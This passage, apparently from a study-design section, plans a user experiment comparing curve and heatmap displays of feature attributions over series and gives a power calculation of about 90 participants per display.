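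The series should differ in length, and some should have large adjacent attributions of opposite sign, as in the running example. Curves and heatmaps are likely to mislead people about these features in different ways.

The study would need about 90 people per display to have an 80% probability of detecting a 10-point difference between two displays, if scores vary as much as they did with exact highlights. The standard deviation of those scores was 23.7 percentage points, because some people had found the rule and others hadn't. The analysis should also count how many people found the rule with each display, since a difference in averages could mean either that a few more people found it or that everyone did slightly better.
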